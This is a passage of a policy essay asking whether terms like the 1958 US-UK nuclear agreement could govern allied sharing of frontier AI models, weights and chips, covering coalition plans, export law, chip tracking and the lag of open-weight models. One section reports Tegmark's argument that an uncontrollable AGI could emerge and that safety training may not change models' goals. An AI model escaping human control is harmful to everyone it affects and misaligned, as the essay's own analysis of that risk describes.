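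All four plans offer something to countries outside the inner group, usually in return for restraint. Under Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would also check whether countries regulated frontier AI properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar those that did not from importing the most advanced chips. Forethought would give countries that stopped frontier training cheap access, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. It would shut other non-members out of all AI-related trade. Zelikow and colleagues would allow China into a broader suppliers' group if it set up a testing institute, but not into the small defence coalition.

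### Why would the United States agree?

Belfield argues that the United States has reasons to include allies even though it leads in AI. They could help pay for a data centre for frontier training, which could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States also depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain, especially TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines for chip factories. He adds that adversaries would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project if several governments knew what it was doing.

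He compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one on seven points. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and most of the advantages would arise only if the project were set up.

Security is the oldest objection to sharing. Belfield says Klaus Fuchs still "haunts" these discussions, though he points out that several of the other atomic spies were American. He proposes strict vetting and guarded sites, including rooms without windows or personal phones, but admits that these measures would slow research and make recruiting researchers harder.

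Forethought also lists threats that allies could make if the United States insisted on acting alone. They could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or sell to China. Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. It is hard to imagine the Netherlands or Canada threatening to attack an American data centre, and Forethought accepts that many of these demands are very unlikely today. It argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

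The US government's behaviour since 2024 is the best evidence against all four plans. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that by May 2026 American AI companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, though some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run later. In June, an order briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that shared values and security interests were no longer enough to secure American technology. Another RUSI commentary, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, notes that the June executive order gave the American government an early look at models before any "trusted partner".

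Zelikow and colleagues wanted to build on the British and American testing institutes because these already worked together. Even this modest plan ran into trouble in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to make the British institute wait. Zelikow and colleagues had foreseen part of the difficulty, warning that the habits and laws of national security work would obstruct a multinational coalition.

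The idea of a coalition still has supporters. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), which the Atlantic Council published eleven days before the June order, called for cross-border coalitions and shared public institutions. The nuclear history gives some support to the argument that a shock could change US policy. Congress changed the law within a year of Sputnik, but by then Britain had its own hydrogen bomb. Most of the coalition plans, however, expect allies to contribute money and chips rather than a rival frontier model.

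### Could a coalition lose control of what it builds?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objects to the goal itself. In *The Hopium Wars* he responds to a strategy described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, deny chips to its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this the "entente" strategy.

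Tegmark argues that if the democracies race, China will race too, and both will take risks with safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but he calls this one a "suicide race" because AGI that nobody can control would be a disaster for both sides, even if the coalition built it first.

The argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it, which Tegmark thinks likely. Companies train models not to say harmful things, but he doubts that this changes the models' goals. He also points out that companies spend much less on control than on making models more capable.

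Tegmark would let companies develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular tasks, under national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to quantify the risk and show that it was acceptably low, as builders of nuclear reactors do. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and coordinate them later.

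Supporters of a coalition reply that a lead makes caution possible. Aschenbrenner imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because some safety measurements look ambiguous. A project with a secure lead could accept the delay, while a company with rivals close behind might not dare. Forethought also thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. A comment below Tegmark's essay argues that one has to weigh the loss of control against the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks authoritarian rule is much more likely could accept a good deal of Tegmark's argument and still want the democracies to develop advanced AI first.

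A lead over China only helps if the coalition is willing to use it up by pausing for a while. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions to get ahead would find that decision hard to explain to their voters. Forethought's proposal would also fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related criticism that presenting AI as a national security issue helps create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner says he is only predicting.

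Tegmark's alternative has a gap too, because a government that doubts the danger or suspects the other side of cheating has little selfish reason to hold back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to close this gap by proposing an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

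On balance, Tegmark's objection is serious for Aschenbrenner and Forethought, who both want a coalition to build superintelligence. It is much weaker against Zelikow and colleagues, who take no position on how close AGI is or whether governments should pursue it.

### Building without Washington

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote their blueprint for "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and some computing infrastructure, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

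Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries face two bad choices. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut off the service, hold back its best models or set worse terms. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. The researchers think a joint project is the only affordable way to avoid both.

The project would have a few main research centres, fewer than one per member, so that enough good people worked in the same place. Countries could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences in return. The founders would decide whether members got the weights or only hosted access. Managers would be able to act quickly under the oversight of member states, without long negotiations over every decision.

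### Do the money, chips and talent add up?

The blueprint estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%. In October 2025, recorded clusters in the United States had the computing power of about 1,079,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Those in the other six G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 combined. Belfield's paper had assumed that a single cluster would have about 100,000 H100s for the GPT-5 generation and a million for the next generation.

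European plans would narrow the gap. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and France planned a large machine, Alice Recoque, for 2026. The EU also plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, which are data centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each. Together they would hold over half a million chips, but across several sites. Training one model across distant data centres is possible but less efficient. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took roughly twice as long to train this way.

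The blueprint projects that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. The cluster to run it on would cost $20.6 billion. The EU assets the plan relies on are worth over €20 billion, so the money already committed would cover about one such cluster. That would leave little for researchers' salaries, failed experiments or the next generation of chips, and a leading company may train several large models a year.

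Those estimates, which are based on historical trends, may also be too low. The blueprint reports that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times its own figure for that year. Rich countries could still pay if they wanted to. The blueprint shows that a group of them could afford to start competing at the frontier, but it doesn't show that they have set aside enough money to continue.

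The supply of chips is a bigger weakness. The paper acknowledges in its notes that computing power in practice means American-produced chips, and that its plan assumes continued access to them. The United States could therefore stop a project designed to escape American control, much as it refused France's bomb designers a computer in the 1960s, which Plan Calcul did not replace with a French one.

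The allies have something to bargain with, because American chip companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield thinks a joint project without the United States could be credible enough to give the allies some leverage, but calls it "very much a second-best alternative". Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and he doubts they could easily replace it.

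The paper's claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people born in Europe or India who have built their careers in California, so it doesn't show how many would move. Citation counts also measure the influence of papers, often old ones, rather than recent experience of training very large models. The paper suggests that high pay and a responsible mission would bring people home. Some would surely come, but they would have to leave the best-equipped laboratories in the world.

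The French company Mistral is the clearest example of what Europe can do with less money. The blueprint cites it, along with China's DeepSeek, as a developer that spent less than the leaders and produced models below the frontier but comparable with it. Its hope is that a larger project could do better by betting on new methods instead of matching American spending. That is possible, but American companies can copy a good method once it becomes known and run it on many more chips.

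A project on these terms could probably build a useful model that its members controlled. Keeping up with the frontier year after year would take far more money than Europe had committed by late 2025, as well as American permission to buy the chips. The paper partly answers this by arguing that even a project that fell short would leave its members with better infrastructure and more skilled people. It also concedes that only a competitive frontier model would free them from choosing between dependence and weakness.

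### Using models instead of building them

Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, who wrote RUSI's proposal, think middle powers should not try to build the largest models. They argue that a model nearly as good as the best is enough for most purposes, and that a country gains more from using one widely in factories, hospitals and the armed forces than from building the largest one. Britain and Canada have good researchers but often fail to turn their work into practical systems.

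Their partnership would have five parts:

- a joint fund for military AI that is ready to use
- shared procurement and standards
- joint testing, building on AISI's experience
- exercises that try out systems under realistic military conditions
- exchanges of staff, with higher pay for specialists in Canadian government

This would be much cheaper than a frontier project, and Canada has already announced a £1.1 billion strategy for its own computing infrastructure. Buying together would also give the two countries more bargaining power.

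Abecassis and colleagues make the best argument against relying on deployment, which is that the more thoroughly a country builds someone else's model into its hospitals and armed forces, the more harm the supplier can do by withdrawing it. RUSI lists London-based Google DeepMind among Britain's strengths, but an American company owns it.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, would partly solve this problem. But the blueprint argues that licences can forbid some uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military ones. It also predicts that governments will stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall.

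A six-month delay hardly matters to a hospital that wants help with paperwork, but it could matter a great deal to an agency defending a power grid against an attacker who has the newest model. A deployment partnership would therefore meet most civilian needs while leaving Britain and Canada dependent on American companies for some of their most sensitive needs.

The two countries could also start on it without asking the United States. The AI security partnership they renewed in October 2026 already covers common standards and some testing work, but not joint procurement or a fund for military AI.

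## Would the terms of 1958 work for frontier AI and shared compute?

The main clauses of the 1958 agreement were an entry test, American judgement over each release, limits on use, security rules and a ban on passing anything on. Some of these would carry over fairly well if the United States offered Britain a similar treaty on AI. Two differences would cause trouble. The US government owned its weapon designs but doesn't own the models, and a model loses its value in months.

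### Who would qualify?

In 1958 the Joint Committee wanted an ally that could make a variety of weapons by itself, with laboratories, factories, a testing station and trained people. A few test explosions were not enough. The nearest AI equivalent is a country whose own organisations can train several kinds of competitive model. It would need large data centres, researchers who have trained such models before and an institute that can test the results. A country that had only adapted someone else's published model would not qualify.

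Britain would probably fail this test. It has a testing station, AISI, and many of the people needed. It also hosts Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, but Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists DeepMind as American in its table of models. That seems right for this purpose, because the 1958 test was based on what an ally could do alone, and Britain could not count on keeping DeepMind's models if the American parent company or the US government objected.

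France has a better claim because Mistral is French and trains its own models, though they are below the frontier. A literal copy of the 1958 test might therefore admit France and exclude Britain. But unless Mistral's models were better than the best model anyone can download, Washington would learn little from its success and have little reason to trade. The range between downloadable models and the frontier is narrow, and a country that reached it in January could have dropped out by December, whereas a better American hydrogen bomb did not undo Britain's achievement in building its own.

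Congress also meant the test to keep American help from creating new nuclear powers. That concern matters less for frontier AI because anyone can download a model a few months behind the best, so giving one more ally access does much less to spread the technology.

A more promising test, in Article I of the 1958 agreement, is whether an ally makes "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. Britain could cite AISI as one such contribution. Washington could also approve individual organisations instead of countries, as it did in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter that first relaxed the ban on Mythos 5 exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Those partners were American, but a treaty could add a British electricity company or cybersecurity agency.

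### Who owns the secret?

Government laboratories produced the American weapon designs, and the law made them Restricted Data, so Washington already had any warhead design it decided to share with Britain. But a frontier model belongs to the company that trained it. The government needs legal authority to stop the company from sharing the model, and a separate means of making the company share it.

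Stopping the transfer of weights is the easier part. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology that matters to national security. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for these powers because they are the technology itself. No entry on the control list covers weights now, because the Trump administration dropped the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. But the department can write to a company directly, as it did in June, or put a new technology in a temporary category while it writes a permanent rule. Mondaq points out that the second option would at least show every developer where the threshold was.

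Weights that are already public are much harder to control. Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software. The emergency law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials".

The legal basis for controlling hosted access is doubtful. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the department's powers to remote use, which suggests that its members thought the existing powers were insufficient. The bill was still pending in December, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already issued a rule in November on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, announced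 in BIS (2026). The rule covers access to chips, so it does not settle whether someone in London who sends a prompt to Claude is receiving an export.

None of these laws would make a company share anything. Export controls let officials forbid or permit a transfer, but Anthropic could receive a licence to send its weights to Britain and not use it. It would want to know who was paying, who was liable for accidents and who could make copies. A treaty between two governments would not bind the companies that hold the models. The US government could buy the right to share a model, Congress could pass a law requiring it, or the companies could sign contracts under the treaty. Westinghouse sold Britain a submarine reactor under the 1958 agreement with both governments' approval, which is a precedent for such contracts.

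Congress also gave the 1958 exchange a firmer footing than export law provides. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department has broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress. A proposed AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role, but mainly to make it harder for future administrations to loosen the rules on China, rather than to give allies the protection they need.

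At a G7 summit lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer as well as their customers if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An AI treaty that copied Article V, under which each country cooperates "in accordance with its applicable laws", would still let Washington cut off its ally. Britain could accept that wording in 1958 because Congress had just passed a law permitting the exchange. Rozenshtein argues that Congress will have to write a law for AI too, with proper standards and a defined process.

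### One release at a time

Under Article II, the country that holds a weapon design decides whether to release it, one design at a time. This suited nuclear weapons, because a new warhead took years to develop.

The most capable AI model changes far more often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The 1958 law required military agreements to be submitted to Congress sixty days before they took effect. If each model had to wait that long, a typical leader would lose the lead before an ally received it. A review by officials could be quicker but still take up much of a model's time in the lead, particularly if it had no deadline, like the review the White House asked for in September.

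So the treaty would have to cover models in advance. It might let British customers buy any model that a developer sells to American customers. This would remove the case-by-case judgement that Congress insisted on in 1958, and an administration that wants to see every new model first seems very unlikely to agree to it.

The 1958 rules on ending the exchange would be more useful. Neither country could stop it for the first ten years, and after that only with a year's notice. A year would give a British hospital that relied on an American model time to buy chips, test alternatives and retrain staff. In June the notice was a few hours. But a promise of notice would offer little protection if the Commerce Department could override it with a letter, so Congress would have to write the notice period into law.

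### Use, security and other partners

Article V requires each country to use what it receives only for defence plans in the mutual interest. This hardly constrained Britain, since a warhead design has few other uses. But the same frontier model can look for flaws in a military network and summarise a patient's notes, so a defence-only treaty would waste most of its value. The limits in a broader treaty would be hard to enforce once the ally had the weights. A developer that hosts the model can block particular requests, which is one reason American officials would probably prefer hosting it to handing over the weights.

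Article IV, which lets the recipient use information at its own risk, would be easy to apply to AI but might not suit the recipient. An engineer can check a drawing against the laws of physics, but nobody can yet be sure how a model will behave from reading its weights. An ally that accepted a model without a guarantee would have to rely on its own testers, though Britain is better placed than most countries to do this testing.

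The security rule would have to change, because the standard for AI would need to rise as models became more dangerous. Article VI forbids either country to let its standards fall below those in force at the start. Belfield judged in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. At that level, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield's judgement is now two years old, but a treaty signed then with the 1958 wording would have set a weak minimum.

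The 1958 agreement is a closer precedent for vetting people. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), a presidential memorandum in June told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their models, including by helping to vet staff. The article also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether. A treaty could spare British researchers such a ban if both governments agreed on a common clearance.

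Strict security matters more for model weights than it did for most nuclear secrets. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so they fit on a portable drive. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union bomb secrets, but it still had to build plants to make plutonium. Someone who stole a model like Kimi K3 would need a few dozen suitable chips and could start running it the same week. If the agreement ended, the supplier could not recover the weights. The ally could promise to delete its copy, but nobody could verify that it had.

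Terms like those of 1958 could limit Britain's work with the European Union, because Article VII forbids either country to pass on the other's information without permission. This hardly matters for hosted access, which a European agency can usually buy for itself, but it matters a great deal for weights. If AISI or a British company adapted an American model, the result would contain American technology, and Britain could not offer it to Brussels without American permission, much as it cannot show France an American-derived warhead. A patent rule like Article IX would also give the United States rights in whatever British researchers invented along the way. Distillation would complicate this further, because some of the new model's abilities would come from the American model's answers, and no one could remove them.

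Britain and France worked around a similar problem at Valduc, where they share the X-ray machines but keep their warheads private. AISI could likewise give the EU its methods, and even its simulated networks, without disclosing what an unreleased American model did in them. The Europeans would still have to arrange their own access to the models.

Compute is easier to share in this way. An hour on one chip is as good as an hour on an identical one, so the 1959 rule on mixed plutonium would also work for a data centre that Britain had filled partly with American help. The data centre could rent out time to a European project as long as it reserved enough for the agreed work. It would have to vet its customers, though, because the November chip rule makes data centres check whether customers have owners in countries under American arms embargoes (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new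 restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That check would exclude a company with a Chinese parent but not a French university.

### Bombs, designs and missiles

Britain received American nuclear technology in three main forms: bombs that stayed in American custody (Project E), a design that it built for itself (Red Snow), and missiles that it bought (Polaris and later Trident). Hosted access to AI models, transferred weights and purchased compute resemble these respectively, some more closely than others.

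Hosted access gives the ally even less than Project E did. Tech Policy Press explains that the weights never leave American territory, so the ally gets access to a capability but does not possess the technology. Under Project E, the American bombs were on British airfields, and withdrawing them would have meant physically removing them. The developer of a hosted model may also be able to see what the ally does with it. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Doing similar work on a hosted model would put a list of those weaknesses on someone else's servers.

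Transferred weights are closer to a finished warhead, the one thing the 1958 agreement excluded from transfer, than to the design Britain used for Red Snow. As with Red Snow, the ally would hold the weights and need nobody's permission to use them. But the American design showed British scientists how the warhead worked, and they still had to adapt it and make it. Weights can be run as they are and reveal little about how to train the next model. The developer's training methods are closer to a design, so an AI treaty that followed the 1958 agreement faithfully would share the methods and withhold the weights. American companies might well prefer the opposite, since licensing one ageing model gives away less than explaining how they make new ones.

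Purchased compute resembles the Polaris missiles, which Britain fitted with its own warheads. A country that buys American chips can run whatever model it has, but it depends on the supplier for replacements and repairs. The chips' location also matters, because a jointly owned data centre in Texas would be about as exposed to an American order as a hosted model, while one in Scotland would keep running despite one.

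Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, has developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update for customers to install themselves. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require such tracking, which would let officials find a chip but not disable it.

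Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, wants to go further. He plans to propose next year that operators of advanced processors need a licence, and that each chip check the licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He wants to stop smuggling to China, but if the same chips went to allies, a British data centre would run only while Washington renewed its licence. Britain's control over the chips would then resemble its control over bombs held in American custody more than over the missiles it bought. An ally negotiating over compute should care more about this than about the price.

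The November rule is another reason for caution. Besides the embargoed countries, it requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary judged the risk of chips being diverted from them "higher-than-normal". Johnson reports that companies with sales under way had ninety days to get a licence, and that the department skipped the usual public consultation. Thailand is on the list even though it is an American ally. Britain is not on the list and has no obvious reason to expect to be, but no treaty prevents the United States from adding it.

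Britain's actual arrangement fits none of these forms, because AISI has access for testing. It can examine a model before release, sometimes without safeguards, and learn what attacks the model makes possible, but that doesn't give a British hospital a model to defend itself with. An ordinary subscriber can use a model every day but doesn't know what it would do without its safeguards. Testing and use were less sharply separated in the nuclear exchange, because Aldermaston could build what it had studied. A treaty that guaranteed testing would be worth having and would require little of the United States, but it wouldn't by itself protect access for British users, who lost two models in June even though AISI had tested both.

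### How long is exclusive access worth having?

The 1958 exchange was valuable to Britain partly because no other country could get the same designs and because a good warhead design stays useful for decades. Open-weight models limit how long privileged access to a closed model stays valuable.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Using a different index, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a similar lag on 3 December, when the score of the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was one that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

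An ally might not want to depend on a Chinese model. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so avoiding Chinese models would roughly double the lag.

The gap is also wider in some of the areas governments worry about most. AISI found that open models trail by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had few of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag near the top of AISI's range. US government testers judged one Chinese model about eight months behind in May and another about six months behind in July. Outside those areas,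 the gap was also about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The average lag of four months can also mislead anyone planning for a cut-off. Epoch AI puts the average gap in ability at 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model that matches the frontier of four months ago can still need more than four months to reach the current one.

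An ally needs early access to each new AI release to keep its advantage, even in defending networks, where a few months' lead matters most. Britain, by contrast, could use the designs it saw in 1958 for years without seeing another. The United States can stop supplying new models much more easily than it can take back knowledge.

Open models give allies some bargaining power. France had no equivalent in 1958, because nobody was publishing warhead designs. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argues that unpredictable American decisions about access are pushing customers towards Chinese models. In June, the month of the Anthropic order, use of American models on OpenRouter, a popular marketplace, rose by two-thirds, while use of Chinese ones tripled. The Chinese models are far cheaper, which must explain much of that.

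### An illustration: Washington cuts an ally off

The table shows what an ally would still hold under each form of sharing if the United States ended all AI cooperation with it overnight, stopping hosted access and sending no more weights or chips. This hypothetical case assumes that open models stay about four months behind the frontier, that the ally is willing to use Chinese ones, and that nobody can disable chips remotely.

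| Form of sharing | After a day | After four months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Saved answers and test results, but no model | An open model roughly as good as the one it lost, if it has chips | Newer open models, on whatever chips it could find |
| Transferred weights, run on its own chips | The same model as before | The same model, now roughly level with the best open one | An outdated model, and staff who know how to run and adapt one |
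| Purchased compute at home | All its chips, and any open model | The same chips, and better open models | Most of its chips, now well behind new ones, with no replacements |

On the first day, the ally with the weights is clearly the best off. The ally with chips can load an open model within days and accept a drop in quality. The ally that relied on hosted access is in trouble, probably more than the table shows, because it had less reason to buy chips. It also has the most software to rewrite.

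The weights lose their special value after four months, so an ally that kept them as a reserve against a cut-off would no longer have one. The reserve might last six or seven months in cybersecurity, and a government that ruled out Chinese models could count on about six months for general work.

Two years after a cut-off, the chips would matter most. At the recent rate, the leading model would have changed perhaps a dozen times, and nobody would choose to run the one from before the cut-off. Most of the chips would probably still work, since cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, although that is an accounting estimate and not a measured lifetime. They would use more electricity for each task than new chips, and the ally would slowly run out of spares.

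With AI, the hardware lasts longer than the design, which is the reverse of the nuclear case. Two years after a break with Washington, Britain would still have known how to build Red Snow, and the weapon would have been as destructive as ever. Britain's missiles, however, would eventually have failed without American servicing.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. If chips had to check an American licence, the purchased data centre could shut down on the first day and leave the ally unable to run the transferred weights there. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the ally with hosted access would have only the models it had already downloaded, and the ally with transferred weights would keep its advantage for much longer. Models already in circulation can't be withdrawn, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of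 Open-Weight Models*, but nobody has promised to publish the next ones.

### What might stay scarce

Someone who thinks exclusive access will remain valuable can reply that a downloaded file is only part of what a country needs.

Chips are the best example. According to a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, covered by Tom's Hardware, open models lag by 4.4 months overall, but most people who have the largest ones cannot run them. Mozilla recommends 64 or more AI processors for Kimi K3. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top one, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A government can afford 64 processors, but serving millions of patients and civil servants takes far more, and training a rival model takes more still.

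The supply of AI chips is also easier to control than the supply of nuclear materials was. Belfield counts between one and three manufacturers for many steps in making AI chips, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of countries that control nuclear exports. He also expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. His forecast assumes that larger training runs keep producing better models, and he accepts that the argument weakens if they don't or if somebody finds a much cheaper method.

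The lag figures are also doubtful because they compare only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An ally with access to those models would be further ahead of the open models than any index shows, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

The gap could also grow if American companies offered their best models only to a few trusted partners, because some open developers seem to rely partly on distillation and would have fewer answers to learn from. A wider gap would make membership of the trusted group more valuable and give Washington a reason to keep the group small.

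This reply is persuasive about chips and probably right about unreleased models. It is less useful to a country deciding whether to bargain for weights, because American companies and officials will be least willing to hand over the models that stay private. An ally would do better to ask for compute on its own soil, a promise of replacements, and no remote licence check.

It could also ask for joint working groups like those that grew out of the 1958 agreement, in which British and American researchers would meet regularly to compare how they train, test and secure models. Researchers would keep the methods they learned after the meetings stopped, and a good method usually stays useful after the model it produced is obsolete. But the American researchers who know most about training frontier models work for competing companies, which keep their training methods from rivals and have little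 reason to share them with a foreign government.
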